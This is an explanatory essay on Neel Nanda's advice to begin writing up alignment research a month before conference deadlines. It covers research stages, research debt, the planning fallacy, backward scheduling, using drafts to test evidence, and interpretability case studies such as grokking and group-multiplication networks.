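# Planning time for writing and distillation in alignment research

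## What the advice says and whom it is for

Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems act as people intend, publish much of their work at machine learning conferences, which have fixed submission deadlines. They often run experiments until the deadline is close and then rush the write-up. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, considers this a mistake and advises turning to the write-up a month before the deadline. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how AI models work internally, through their learned weights and the activations they compute as they run. A write-up here can be a conference paper, a preprint or a blog post.

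Nanda published the advice twice in 2025, in *How I Think About My Research Process* on 26 April and in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* on 12 May. These are the first and last of the four posts in his sequence on his research process.

Nanda offers two explanations for why people leave writing so late. In May he wrote that many find it less fun than research, so they do the experiments first. In April he wrote that people think a write-up wastes time they could spend on research. Setting a date in the calendar may be enough for someone who merely dislikes writing, but someone who believes that writing is not research needs to be persuaded. Nanda argues that the write-up is part of the research process.

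### Four stages of a project

In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda divides a project into ideation, exploration, understanding and distillation, and gives each a goal.

Ideation means choosing a problem. It can take a long search, or almost no time if a mentor hands the researcher a question.

The goal of exploration is to gain information. The researcher may have no hypothesis, only a loose question such as what changes inside a language model when developers fine-tune it for chat. Nanda thinks junior researchers often get stuck here because they believe they should already have a hypothesis and a clear next step. He advises them to run many quick experiments and keep asking whether they are learning anything.

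The understanding stage begins once the researcher can write down a specific hypothesis and has some idea of what evidence would show whether it is true. Nanda gives the example that chat models store a summary of the user's prompt in the special token that marks the end of a turn. The researcher's goal at this stage is to convince themselves that the hypothesis is true or that it is false.

Distillation starts when researchers have enough evidence to be "fairly convinced" of the answer. They compress their findings into a few claims, back the claims with evidence and write them up. (In machine learning, distillation also means training a small model on a larger one's outputs.) A claim is a specific statement that the author asks the reader to believe. Nanda uses "narrative" to mean one to three claims, together with their evidence and the reason they matter.

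Nanda's own paper on grokking shows how much he compresses. Grokking is when a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly begins to solve new ones. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda says the project was more like two papers, and he reduces it to two claims. The team had fully reverse-engineered a tiny network that does modular addition, and the network's mechanism formed gradually, well before it suddenly began to solve new examples. He thinks readers will remember little more than that, so the author should choose what they remember.

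Besides compression, this stage requires the author to build a case that would persuade a sceptical outsider. Nanda calls this a higher standard than convincing oneself, because the outsider is more doubtful and has not watched the evidence accumulate. He asks for sanity checks, sound statistics and comparisons with strong baselines, meaning the best existing or simpler methods. He also wants a lot of time for red-teaming, which here means looking for mistakes in one's own argument and for rival explanations. The author then writes the prose, which has to be clear but does not need much polish.

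Much of distillation is experimental work, so setting aside a month for it does not mean stopping research four weeks early. If distillation shows that things are messier than they looked, Nanda is content for the researcher to go back to understanding or even to exploration, and does not count this as failure.

### The recommendation in his words

In April Nanda wrote that he typically recommends that his scholars "make a start on distillation a month before conference deadlines". In May he wrote that he usually advises people to switch from understanding to distillation, which means working on the paper itself, "a month before a conference deadline, if at all possible".

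The wording changed slightly in those two weeks. Starting distillation can still leave most of the week for open questions, whereas switching to it changes the main activity. The phrase "if at all possible" softens the advice by conceding that some projects will not manage this. Both versions count back from the deadline and neither sets writing time as a fraction of the project, so a short project and a long one both get a month.

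He is most confident about the early part of the writing. In April he called the write-up a great use of time "at least for the first draft". In May he wanted authors to spend much of their time redrafting, getting feedback and thinking about weaknesses, which is hard to fit into a last-minute rush.

The month is in some tension with the definition of the stage, because distillation begins when the evidence is good enough, regardless of any conference deadline. A researcher who has the evidence early can begin early, but the advice gives less help if the month arrives and the researcher is still unconvinced. Nanda does say that authors can match the confidence of a claim to the strength of its evidence. For instance, they can report that they found at least one example of something without saying that it generally happens. The researcher could therefore go ahead with a modest paper or let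 the deadline pass.

He suggests judging whether a project is ready by listing everything learned from it, preferably showing the list to someone else, and asking how comfortable one would be defending each item. He admits that beginners will find this hard to judge and tells them to consult a more experienced researcher if they can.

### His reasons

Nanda wants to protect writing time for the sake of the reader and for the sake of the author.

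Nanda says that research matters only if people read it, understand it and build on it, so a sound result in an unreadable paper has little effect. In April he added that such a paper also does little for the researcher's reputation and career.

Nanda thinks that writing forces authors to clarify what they know, and that they often notice holes and missing experiments while writing. He reports that people commonly say they did not really understand their project until they wrote it up, and he says much the same of himself in the May post.

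Some of these considerations support starting a month ahead more strongly than others. Concern for readers justifies spending many hours on a paper, but the author could spend some of those hours revising a preprint after the deadline. Gaps in the author's own understanding need to be found earlier, because an experiment discovered to be missing the night before submission cannot be added in time. Feedback also needs an early draft, because colleagues take time to read. So the argument for starting a month ahead, rather than just writing carefully, depends mainly on how often drafts and early readers turn up something worth fixing. Nanda's evidence on this is experience and anecdote, and he does not estimate how often it happens.

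Like Nanda, Sebastian Farquhar says in *How to Write ML Papers* (2024) that authors learn more about their work by writing it up and thinking carefully about how to describe it. Their agreement is some evidence for the claim, though their views are not independent, since Farquhar thanks Nanda for comments on a draft. Farquhar also points readers to Jacob Steinhardt's "Advice for Authors", which this account does not draw on.

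### Research debt

Before Nanda's posts, Chris Olah and Shan Carter complained in *Research Debt*, a March 2017 essay in the online journal Distill, that researchers neglect explanation. They adapted the term from "technical debt", programmers' name for the later trouble caused by a shortcut that saves time now. Research debt builds up when researchers publish ideas without doing the work of making them easy to follow. A 2022 EA Forum post, *distillation and research debt*, lists poor exposition, undigested ideas, and bad abstractions and notation among the forms of this debt.

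Part of Olah and Carter's argument is that an author explains an idea once, while every reader has to work to understand it. If *N* researchers all try to follow one another's work, and each spends effort *a* on explaining and effort *b* on understanding each colleague, the total effort per person grows roughly as *a* + *bN*. Raising *a* to lower *b* therefore saves more effort as the group grows. They give the example of Olah's blog, where the average post had more than 100,000 readers, so saving each reader one second saves about 30 hours in all. Few conference papers have that many readers, so explaining any single paper better saves less time. When following everyone takes too much effort, people retreat into narrower specialities, and the field fragments.

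Olah and Carter use "distillation" more broadly than Nanda does. They mean making difficult ideas easier for a whole field, which someone other than the discoverer may do. They want research distillers to have a recognised role, with a career path and places to learn. Nanda means a stage in one's own project that ends with a submission. When Olah and Carter say that refining an idea can take as much effort as discovering it, they mean the larger task, so the remark does not show that a month is too short. It does count against the view that a write-up only polishes finished work.

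They also explain the neglect differently. In their experience, most good researchers skip distillation because they don't find it worth diverting energy from new results, and because the community does not see it as a real contribution. This is less of a problem for conference papers, since authors do get credit for them. Nanda is addressing people who will write the paper anyway, and he worries that they will write it too late. In *Distilling Research at Scale*, Oderinwale (2025) thinks the wider debt is still growing because explanation has not kept pace with new knowledge.

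### Who the advice fits

Nanda had supervised more than 20 papers when he wrote the two posts, and his experience writing papers was mostly in mechanistic interpretability. He was still at DeepMind in October 2026, when IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reported that he disputed another researcher's view that most neurons in a network are readable.

The scholars he mentions take part in MATS, a mentoring programme for people entering AI safety research. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* describe the Winter 2027 round as 12 weeks at 40 hours a week, in Berkeley and London. In his 2025 call for applicants, *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me*, Nanda planned to take about 32 people into a five-week online phase and then about eight of them into a 12-week research phase. Those eight work in pairs, and each pair meets him for an hour and a half a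 week while it writes a paper.

That group is selected, works full time and is in regular contact with a supervisor who can tell them when a project is ready to write up. Someone who does research alone in the evenings has fewer of these advantages and far fewer working hours in a month. A supervisor who gives most people the same advice also can't easily see what would have happened without it. Nanda has had a good view of what goes wrong in late write-ups, but that doesn't amount to a comparison between people who start writing early and people who start late.

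He gives the same advice for much smaller projects. In the call for applicants, he sets a research task of about 12 hours, with a maximum of 20, allows up to two more hours for an executive summary, and tells people not to rush the write-up.

Nanda expects much of his advice to hold for the rest of machine learning and some of it for other fields, but he finds it hard to say. In April he hoped that his account of research would be useful in any empirical science with short feedback loops. Whether a month is enough depends partly on the length of those loops. An interpretability researcher who spots a missing experiment can often run it the same day, while a team that must retrain a large model may find four weeks too short.

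He says his advice on papers aims more at finding the truth than at getting into conferences, and he acknowledges that this is easier for him than for a researcher who needs publications. He also sees the opposite error, in which people plan a project around acceptance from the start and let that distort their choice of questions.

Nanda also does not claim to follow the advice himself. In a footnote to the May post, he calls it an attempt at a "platonic ideal" and adds that he finds academic papers frustrating to write and much prefers blog posts. The advice may still be right, but his own successful papers are poor evidence for it.

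By September 2025 he was also telling newcomers to mechanistic interpretability that writing is not an afterthought, and that people often first understand what their project was about when they write it up. He makes an exception for those who have just learned the basics, who he thinks should spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each and leave distillation aside unless something good turns up. Write-ups become a serious concern after that, as the projects grow longer. He encourages newcomers to publish them where they can, and thinks a blog post is a fine place to start.

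## Setting the time budget and the date to start drafting

Four weeks contain 20 working days. The simplest way to find out whether that is enough for a given paper is to work back from the submission date, asking at each step what must already exist.

### Counting back from the deadline

In *Writing Advice for Fledging Machine Learning Researchers*, Agustinus Kristiadi tells authors not to wait until the last minute to submit, because servers overload.

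The argument should be settled before the final edit. In *Writing a Research Paper With Me*, a guide for his own students, computer scientist Jimmy Lin says that changes should get smaller as the deadline approaches, because tired authors are likely to make a paper worse. He advises students not to move whole sections two days before the deadline, even if they think of a better way to tell the story. Comments that might lead to such large changes therefore have to arrive earlier.

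Outside feedback requires a complete draft and a reader with time to spare. Lin sets aside a period for each student's paper and warns that if the draft gives him too little to work on, he will turn to other things and may not return for a while. An author should therefore arrange for a reader's time before the draft exists. For authors without a supervisor, *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* suggests swapping papers with someone who is also writing one. Nanda thinks the trade tends to benefit both sides, even though it takes time from each of them before the deadline.

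The full draft needs an outline and some results. Nanda wants authors to collect their main results and make rough figures before they write the prose, though he concedes this is not always possible. Lin's students lay out empty results tables and fill them in as the experiments finish, so they can keep writing in the meantime.

The outline needs to list each claim with the experiments that support it. Nanda asks for feedback at this stage too, because he can comment on bullet points much faster than on eight pages of dense prose. Nanda outlines the introduction next, while Lin starts with the results and leaves the introduction for last, since the claims often shift as results come in. This difference has little effect on the schedule, because Lin has usually discussed the claims with the student well in advance.

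The table below spreads these steps over 20 working days. The allocation is invented, and none of these writers says how many days to spend on each step.

| Step, counting back | What it needs first | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | A finished file | 20 |
| Final edit | Readers' comments | 14–19 |
| Outside feedback | A complete draft and a reader who has kept the time free | 11–13 |
| Full draft | An outline, with results or empty tables | 4–10 |
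| Outline | Claims matched to experiments | 2–3 |
| List of claims | Results the author would defend | 1 |

Allowing one day for the list of claims assumes that the results are sound. Nanda tells authors to check this before they start writing the paper, and ideally to verify every experiment worth mentioning, or at least 75% of them. Lin plans to run experiments twice, once to learn which ones the paper needs and once to produce the numbers for it. The code may change between runs, so old and new results may not be comparable. A plan that leaves out the second run will be too short.

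### Before, during or after the experiments

Kristiadi wants researchers to write before they run any experiments. He compares the process to Bayesian updating, with the first draft as the hypothesis, the experiments as the observations, and the revised draft as the posterior, meaning the belief after the evidence. A draft this early is short, and it makes the author say what the experiments are supposed to settle. Writing first works best for a project with a clear question, such as whether one method beats another. A researcher who is still exploring may have no hypothesis to write down. An author who has already written the story may also look for results that fit it. Nanda warns that people searching for a great narrative are tempted to ignore contradictory results, and writing the narrative first can only increase that temptation.

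Nicholas Carlini, who works on machine learning security, often starts with something even shorter. Before doing the research, he writes only the conclusion he could draw if every experiment came out as he hoped (Carlini, 2026, *How to win a best paper award*). If that conclusion would only repeat the results, he drops the project. This tests whether the question matters, not whether the answer is true. It also takes little time. He starts about five times as many papers as he finishes, so writing a full draft of each would waste a lot of work.

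The neuroscientist Eve Marder recommends starting later, but before the experiments are completely finished. In *Living Science*, an eLife essay subtitled "Love writing", Marder (2019) explains that a missing piece often becomes apparent only when the author tells the story. She has also met this problem as a deputy editor of eLife, which she says often receives papers without appropriate controls. She recommends writing the first draft quickly, because an introduction that took a few hours is easier to throw away than one that took two weeks.

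Nanda suggests starting later still, once the researcher is fairly convinced of a result. The claims are less likely to change by then, so less of the writing will be wasted. But the researcher may have spent weeks becoming convinced by evidence with a gap that an outline would have exposed.

A researcher can follow all four pieces of advice because they concern different documents or stages. Carlini's conclusion is a paragraph, Kristiadi's first draft can be a page, and Marder's is a quick draft of the paper. Nanda's advice is about when the write-up becomes the main work. In a 12-week project, that could mean writing a page in the first week and a rough outline around the middle, then switching to distillation at the end of week eight. For longer projects, *Writing*, a page of notes on Luna Dong's website, recommends writing an informal paper every few months, spending at most two days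 on each, and circulating it among friends and advisers.

Like Nanda, the other writers are going by experience and offer no comparison of early and late starts.

### How far people misjudge their finishing dates

Lin says most students "grossly underestimate" how long they take to write, but he gives no figures. Psychologists have measured a similar tendency, the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long their own tasks will take even when similar tasks have overrun.

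For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were in the final semester of an honours thesis course. They asked each student for three submission dates: the most accurate prediction the student could make, the date if everything went as well as it could, and the date if everything went as badly as it could. The course coordinator recorded the actual submission dates.

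| Prediction | Mean days predicted | Mean days taken | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 27.4 | 55.5 | 10.8% |
| Most accurate guess | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| Worst case | 48.6 | 55.5 | 48.7% |

The students took on average 64% longer than their most accurate guess, and fewer than half met even their worst-case date. The true average overrun was larger, because the 64% leaves out four of the 37 students, who had still not submitted when the records stopped two semesters later. Many guesses were off by no more than five or ten days, but some students finished far later than they had guessed and almost none finished much earlier.

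The predictions were still informative, because students who predicted a later date tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77. Someone who keeps a record of past predictions could therefore use it to correct the next one.

A thesis, like a research paper, is a long project that ends in a written account, and these students were close enough to the end to know what work remained. But each student was working on their own thesis, which was an unfamiliar kind of task. Buehler and colleagues also measured the date of submission, which depends on illness, other courses and procrastination as well as on writing. The study therefore gives no estimate of the percentage by which an experienced team will underestimate its writing time.

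The thesis course also lacked external deadlines, whereas a conference has a fixed one. The second study in the same paper is more relevant because its 62 students had an external deadline for an academic project. On average the project was due in 12.9 days, and the students expected to finish in 5.9 but took 11.0. About 81% met the deadline, but only 39% finished by the time they had predicted. If researchers behave the same way, most will submit on time, but they will have used up the days they meant to keep for revision. Finishing dates correlated strongly with the external deadlines (0.82), so promising a reader a draft by a fixed day may protect those days better than a private target, though the study did not test this.

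Working in a team may not make time estimates more accurate. *Is your time always running out?* (Jarrett, 2005) describes two later studies in which Buehler and other colleagues followed hundreds of business students and found that groups were even more over-optimistic than individuals. Someone outside the project may be a better check, since observers in the 1994 paper overestimated how long another person would take to finish.

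People make these mistakes partly because they imagine the work going to plan. When Buehler and colleagues asked students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a task, 71% of their thoughts concerned plans for the task and its likely progress, 7% concerned past experience, and 3% concerned possible obstacles. In another experiment, the bias disappeared when students had to connect their prediction with relevant past experience. A researcher can do this by comparing the date the last paper's full draft was finished with the date it was due. A beginner without such a record can ask a supervisor for one.

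Planning backwards seems to help as well. *Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016) reports four experiments in which people planned a task from end to beginning, from beginning to end, or in any order they liked. The backward planners predicted later finishing dates each time. Only the fourth experiment compared predicted and actual finishing dates, among 125 people who had finished a project of their own. Forward planners finished 1.93 days closer to the deadline than they had predicted, and people with no set order finished 1.21 days closer. The gap for backward planners was 0.18 days, too small to distinguish from zero.

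The backward planners made more accurate forecasts than the others but did not finish significantly earlier. A more accurate forecast helps a team decide what it can fit in before a deadline. Most of the projects were personal, such as renovating a bathroom, and all were due within two weeks. Wiese and colleagues could not establish why the method worked. In the fourth experiment, backward planners listed no more steps than other people and did not expect more obstacles.

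Participants in the same experiment predicted 17.4 hours of work on average and reported 17.3, but they were wrong about the date. An author may know that a draft will take 40 hours and still miss the date, because meetings, reviewing and another paper take up the week. The 20 days in the plan should therefore be days when the author is free to write.

### What the training programmes schedule

Training programmes have run many projects to completion, so their timetables might show how much time writing needs, but the published timetables give little detail.

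LASR Labs, a full-time programme in London, will run for 13 weeks from 11 January to 9 April 2027. Participants spend the first week assessing possible projects, then teams of three or four have 12 weeks to write and submit a paper. The programme offers writing workshops, but its timetable does not divide the 12 weeks between research and writing. A team that followed Nanda's recommendation would switch to distillation on 15 March, four weeks before the programme ends. Good Friday and Easter Monday fall in those four weeks, which leaves 18 working days.

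*Applying to MATS* describes two milestones in the programme's 12-week phase. The first has been a project proposal or research plan, and the second is a poster at a symposium, so neither is a draft of a paper. The paper can come later in at least one stream, where MATS says fellows frequently receive funding and mentorship after the programme to complete their project, usually leading to a paper. Those fellows should set their drafting date by counting back from the paper's deadline rather than the end of the programme.

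Sydney AI Safety's 2026 fellowship comes closest to reserving a closing period. After a seven-week main programme, it offers three weeks of support for closing projects and planning next steps. The fellowship is part-time, with 5 to 10 hours of project work a week, so the main programme allows 35 to 70 hours in total, which is less than two weeks of full-time work.

Outside alignment, *Stage 3 (2026-2027)*, University College Dublin's guide to its physics laboratories, advises students to split the time for a main experiment into roughly equal thirds for preparation, carrying out the experiment, and final analysis and writing the report. A third of a 12-week project is four weeks, the same as Nanda's month, and both include some analysis. The comparison is loose because a laboratory course gives students a known experiment, and the guide also warns against putting all the emphasis on the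 report.

### Dividing the time

The mathematician Richard Hamming recommended more than a third. *Writing* includes his answer to a question about how he divided his time between reading, writing and research. He said that in his early days he thought a researcher should spend at least as much time on polish and presentation as on the original research. He then said that "at least 50% of the time must go for the presentation", which is the same proportion.

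In a 12-week project, Hamming's half would be 30 working days and Nanda's month would be 20. The difference grows with the length of the project because Nanda's month is fixed. In a six-month project of about 130 working days, Hamming's half would be 65 days, while Nanda would still recommend about 20. The real gap is wider, since Nanda's month includes experiments and Hamming counts presentation separately from research. Hamming offers his figure as a personal judgement, and it would be hard to apply to a short project whose experiments have barely begun to work by the halfway point.

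Nanda suggests, only half joking, splitting writing time about equally among the abstract, the introduction, the figures and everything else. He reasons that effort should match the total time readers spend on each part, which is the number of readers multiplied by the time each one takes. If ten people read the abstract for every one who reads the body, and the body takes ten times as long, readers spend the same total time on both. The same reasoning would give the title a share, but he says he has not worked out how to spend 20% of his time on it.

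Applied to all 20 days, the split would give the abstract five days, more than most authors could use, so it makes more sense as a rule for the final edit. Six days of editing would give each part a day and a half, enough for an author like Carlini, who frequently rewrites an abstract four or five times. Checking the results needs separate time, because the few people who read a methods section closely are the ones most likely to build on the work or find a mistake in it.

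### An invented 12-week project

Suppose a team has 12 weeks, or 60 working days, before a conference deadline. On the third working day of distillation, the team notices from its outline that it is missing a control, a comparison that would rule out a rival explanation of the main result. Running the control and adding it to the paper will take 10 working days.

If the team has set aside 20 working days, it has 17 left when it discovers the gap and 7 left for revision once the control is in the paper. The team can draft the other sections while the control runs, leaving an empty row in the results table. On the timetable given earlier, the complete draft would be ready on day 13 instead of day 10. Readers would still have three days with it, and the final edit would shrink from six days to three.

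If the team has set aside 5 days, 2 remain, which is too few to run the control. The team can either weaken the claim so that it no longer depends on the control or miss the deadline. It would need to set aside at least 13 days to run the control, and that would leave no time for revision.

Even the larger reserve leaves little room for delay. The 10 days for the control are a forecast, and if it overran in the same proportion as the Waterloo theses, it would take about 16 days, leaving less than one day. A student's thesis is a poor guide to how long an experiment will take, but an overrun of that size would not be surprising.

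The team could have protected itself better by outlining earlier. If it had spent three days on an outline at the end of week six, it would have found the gap with 27 working days left and still had 17 after adding the control. This assumes the main result was visible by then, in which case the team would have lost at most three days of research.

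## Using the draft to test the evidence

The team in the last example found its missing control while writing an outline. Nanda's *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* describes a way of writing that should make such discoveries more likely. The writer compresses the project into a few claims, expands them in steps into a full paper, and checks for problems after each step.

### Checking results before drafting

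Some mistakes will not show up in a draft, however careful the author is. If a bug made the code do something unintended, the author will describe the intended experiment, and the description will look fine. This is why Nanda wants authors to check their work before they start writing. He suggests re-implementing critical experiments in a different way, if possible.

In a paper with eight experiments, his minimum of 75% means verifying at least six. He does not explain the figure, and a percentage does not reflect which experiments matter most, so the two left unchecked should be ones that are not essential to the claims. To decide which results to check first, he suggests asking how surprised one would be if a result turned out to come from a bug, noise or a misunderstanding.

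Nanda also wants stricter statistical standards than many fields use. A *p*-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect, and researchers often accept anything below 0.05. He quotes a study of 103 attempts to replicate psychology findings, in which 74% of findings with *p* at or below 0.005 replicated, compared with 28% of those between 0.005 and 0.05. In exploratory work, where a researcher could have tested a great many hypotheses, he would be sceptical of any result that does not reach *p* < 0.001.

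### Compressing the project

Nanda suggests starting to compress a project by describing it aloud to someone and asking them to repeat it back, or by planning a talk about it. The author should end up with a bare version of the narrative, ideally with one to three key experiments for each claim.

Suppose a team has trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, to predict when the model will answer a question wrongly. The team lists its claims, which are that the probe predicts errors and that the model relies on the same internal signal when it expresses doubt. For the first claim, it has a test in which the probe was right 85% of the time. By making the list, the team can see that it has no experiment for the second claim, only a few transcripts that look convincing.

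Nanda then has the author ask three questions about the compressed version.

- Do the experiments genuinely support the claims? The transcripts do not support the second claim, because they show the model expressing doubt without showing what caused it.
- How could the evidence be flawed or misinterpreted? The 85% would mean little if the model answers 85% of the questions correctly, because a classifier that always predicted a correct answer would score just as well.
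- Could the evidence be true but the claim false, and if so how? The probe might really predict which answers are wrong, but only by recognising obscure topics, on which the model makes more mistakes.

The last question, about rival explanations, is the hardest to answer because the author has to think of something that is not in the data. An answer also suggests the next experiment. For example, if the team compares right and wrong answers within a single topic, a probe that only recognises topics will do no better than chance.

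### Expanding it into a paper

Nanda does not link each kind of weakness to a particular step of the expansion, and an alert author might notice any of them sooner. But at each step, the author has to write down something they could leave vague in the previous one.

The team next outlines the introduction, where it must state what is new and what earlier work had shown. It must also explain why anyone would use its probe instead of an existing method, such as checking how much probability the model gave to its own answer. If the team has never compared the two, it is missing a baseline. Nanda says this mistake is especially common in interpretability, where researchers often show that a technique gets decent results without showing that it beats the alternatives. He also warns that people put more effort into tuning their own method than into the baseline, which makes the comparison unfair.

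The outline of the full paper gives every experiment a place in the argument. Nanda tests each part by asking what would go wrong if the author cut it. The outline can also show that the team changed two things at once. If the team used both a probe and a special prompt, it needs to test each without the other, or readers can't tell which one helped.

Drafting figures shows a team how much data it has and how it chose that data. A team planning a figure with three striking transcripts might realise that it picked them by hand from several hundred. Nanda recommends including randomly selected examples and telling readers how selectively the others were chosen. He makes an exception for claims that something happens at least once, since one trustworthy example is enough to prove them.

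The team then writes out the full technical detail. In describing how it chose which layer of the model to probe, it may discover that it used the test questions to choose, which would inflate the 85%. When editing, the team can compare the abstract with the results. The abstract may refer to "language models" when the team tested only one.

### The grokking paper as claims and evidence

Nanda applies this scheme to his own paper on grokking, a network's seemingly sudden switch from memorising examples to solving new ones. The network in the paper adds two numbers, *a* and *b*, modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113.

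In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) concluded that the network turns each number into waves at five main frequencies. For every possible answer *c*, it computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) at each frequency *w* and adds the results. All five waves peak at the correct answer and tend to cancel out elsewhere.

The table follows Nanda's breakdown, with results from the paper filled in. Loss measures the network's error, and an epoch is one pass through the training data.

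| Claim | Evidence | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| The team fully reverse-engineered a tiny network | Weights | Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, account for almost all of the map from neurons to outputs |
| | Outputs | The formula above explains 95% of the variation in the outputs |
| | Interventions | Deleting any of the five frequencies raises the loss sharply; deleting everything else lowers it by 70% |
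| The mechanism formed gradually, well before the network began to solve new examples | Restricted loss, which keeps only the five frequencies | It starts to fall before the loss on new examples does |
| | Excluded loss, which removes only those frequencies | It rises between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while the ordinary losses stay flat |

The different kinds of evidence for the first claim make up for each other's weaknesses. The network might never use a pattern found in its weights, but the deletions show that it depends on this one. The deletions alone would not show what the network does with the five frequencies.

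The second claim depends on the first, because the two special losses track the mechanism only if the team identified it correctly. The team also had to study the finished network before it knew which frequencies to look for earlier in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that researchers typically work backwards like this, and still describes the mechanism as Nanda and colleagues did. In the 2023 paper, Nanda and colleagues do not claim that these measures can predict when a network will grok, and they say that researchers lack a theory for making such predictions.

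Nanda wrote the breakdown more than two years after the paper and calls it somewhat stylised. It is a good example of a finished set of claims, but it does not show which experiments, if any, the team added because of something they noticed while drafting.

### What to do about a gap

An author who finds a gap can run the missing experiment, weaken the claim, report a negative result or go back to an earlier stage. The right choice depends on what is missing and how much of the month is left.

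Running the experiment makes most sense when one feasible test would distinguish between the claim and its rival, as the single-topic comparison would for the probe. Because the claim is already written down, the team can state in advance what result it expects. Nanda asks authors to track which results came before they formed the claim and which came after, since a confirmed prediction is more impressive than an explanation fitted to known results.

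An author can weaken a claim by narrowing it or by hedging it. The team that tested one model can narrow its claim to that model. If the probe beat the baseline by a small margin that varied between runs, the team can call the evidence for an advantage tentative. Neither change deals with a rival explanation that fits the results equally well. If the team knew that topic could explain all the results, claiming "suggestive evidence" that the probe detects errors would still mislead readers, so the team would have to name that possibility in the paper.

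If the probe is no better than the simple baseline, the team has a negative result. Nanda thinks negative results about promising ideas are valuable, but warns that many reviewers seem to disagree. He also points out that a project can fail through bad luck or incompetence, which makes failure hard to interpret. The team would need to show that it used the method properly, perhaps by reproducing a case where probes are known to work.

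Sometimes the draft shows that the author no longer has a clear hypothesis. If the probe works on some topics and fails on others for no apparent reason, hedging the claim will not help much, and the team should return to understanding or exploration.

### Does writing reveal weak evidence?

Nanda, in *How I Think About My Research Process*, and Marder both report from experience that writing exposes missing experiments. They have seen a lot of research, but their reports don't show how much of this is due to writing itself, because authors who start a draft also reread old results and show the work to colleagues. People may also remember the drafts that exposed a serious gap better than the many that exposed nothing. Nanda's procedure begins with talking to someone, so some of the benefit may come from explaining the work in any form.

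Most of the controlled studies in meta-analyses of writing and learning involve schoolchildren. *The Effects of Writing on Learning in Science, Social Studies, and Mathematics* (Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay, 2020) combined 56 experiments with pupils in grades 1 to 12. Pupils who wrote about the material learned more, scoring on average 0.30 standard deviations higher than the comparison group. That difference puts a typical pupil in the writing group ahead of about 62% of the comparison group. *Learning through writing* (Clearing House Unterricht, 2023), a review of this meta-analysis, reports a total of 6,235 pupils and a confidence interval of 0.20 to 0.41 for the effect.

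Wexler reports in *The Writing Effect* that 18% of the studies found that writing reduced learning. Clearing House Unterricht lists an effect of 0.42 for argumentative writing, which most resembles a research paper, and 0.34 for informational writing. But only seven studies tested argumentative writing, and Graham and colleagues found no reliable differences between types of writing.

*Science Writing Interventions and Student Achievement*, a smaller and newer meta-analysis presented as a conference poster in April 2026, found a much larger effect of 0.726 across 10 experiments with 3,255 school pupils. That figure combines achievement in science with achievement in writing, which writing lessons would be expected to improve. Explanatory writing did better than argumentative writing in this analysis, which is another reason not to make much of the 0.42.

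Evidence on older students may improve soon. A planned meta-analysis of 200 to 300 college studies has funding until June 2027, according to the Institute of Education Sciences' *Meta-analysis of College Writing Interventions on Writing and Learning Outcomes* (2024). But studies of students learning established material, at any age, test whether the students have learned answers their teacher already knows. Nanda's case is different because a researcher needs to notice that a result nobody has checked may be wrong.

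Research on the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overestimate their understanding of how things work, comes closer to what Nanda describes. *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts the original experiments by Rozenblit and Keil. Participants rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked, then rated their understanding lower. The drop was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures. Other researchers have found the illusion in experts as well as novices. In *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) found the illusion again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants in total.

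This supports the common remark that people did not really understand their project until they wrote it up. It does not show that writing was essential, since explaining the device aloud might have had the same effect. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. If so, another possible reason for the drop is that some participants answered an easier question the first time and understood what was meant when they were asked for an explanation.

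The controlled studies therefore make it plausible that writing helps authors notice what they do not understand. None of them measures how often a draft leads a researcher to a missing experiment, so that part of the advice is still supported only by testimony.

### A prediction that came true for the wrong reason

A draft can also pass Nanda's checks and still be wrong, as his own work shows. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied small networks that learn to combine elements of a mathematical group. Their main example was the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Given two rearrangements, the network must predict the result of doing one after the other.

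Their explanation generalised the one in the grokking paper. They proposed that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and picks the answer that best matches the product. Nanda says he came up with the algorithm before the team had its key evidence and felt very confident about it.

The evidence then seemed to support him. Two patterns that the algorithm predicted explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's outputs. When the team deleted the main part of the neurons' activity that corresponded to the matrix product, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55. The paper had four lines of evidence, mostly modelled on those in the grokking paper, so a table of its claims would have looked just as convincing as the one above.

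In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the setup and reached a different conclusion. They found that neurons sort rearrangements into sets called cosets, such as all those that put object five first. Each neuron helps to rule out one set, and enough neurons together identify the answer. Counting the sets that two rearrangements share gives scores that correlate with those from the matrix algorithm, so the outputs could look as Nanda had predicted without any matrix multiplication. Stander and colleagues judged most of the earlier evidence consistent with both explanations and could not replicate the rest.

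In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argued that both earlier teams had correctly described individual neurons but had not worked out how the neurons combine. Their new explanation included both teams' observations, and they tested it by trying to prove from it that a network reaches a certain accuracy. They could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks. The coset explanation gave no useful guarantee for any of the 100, though Wu and colleagues caution that a failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation.

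They also took the interventions that Stander and colleagues had used to confirm the coset explanation and repeated them on a network where they knew that explanation could not hold. The results changed in the same direction as in the original experiments, so an intervention can produce the predicted result even when the explanation behind the prediction is false.

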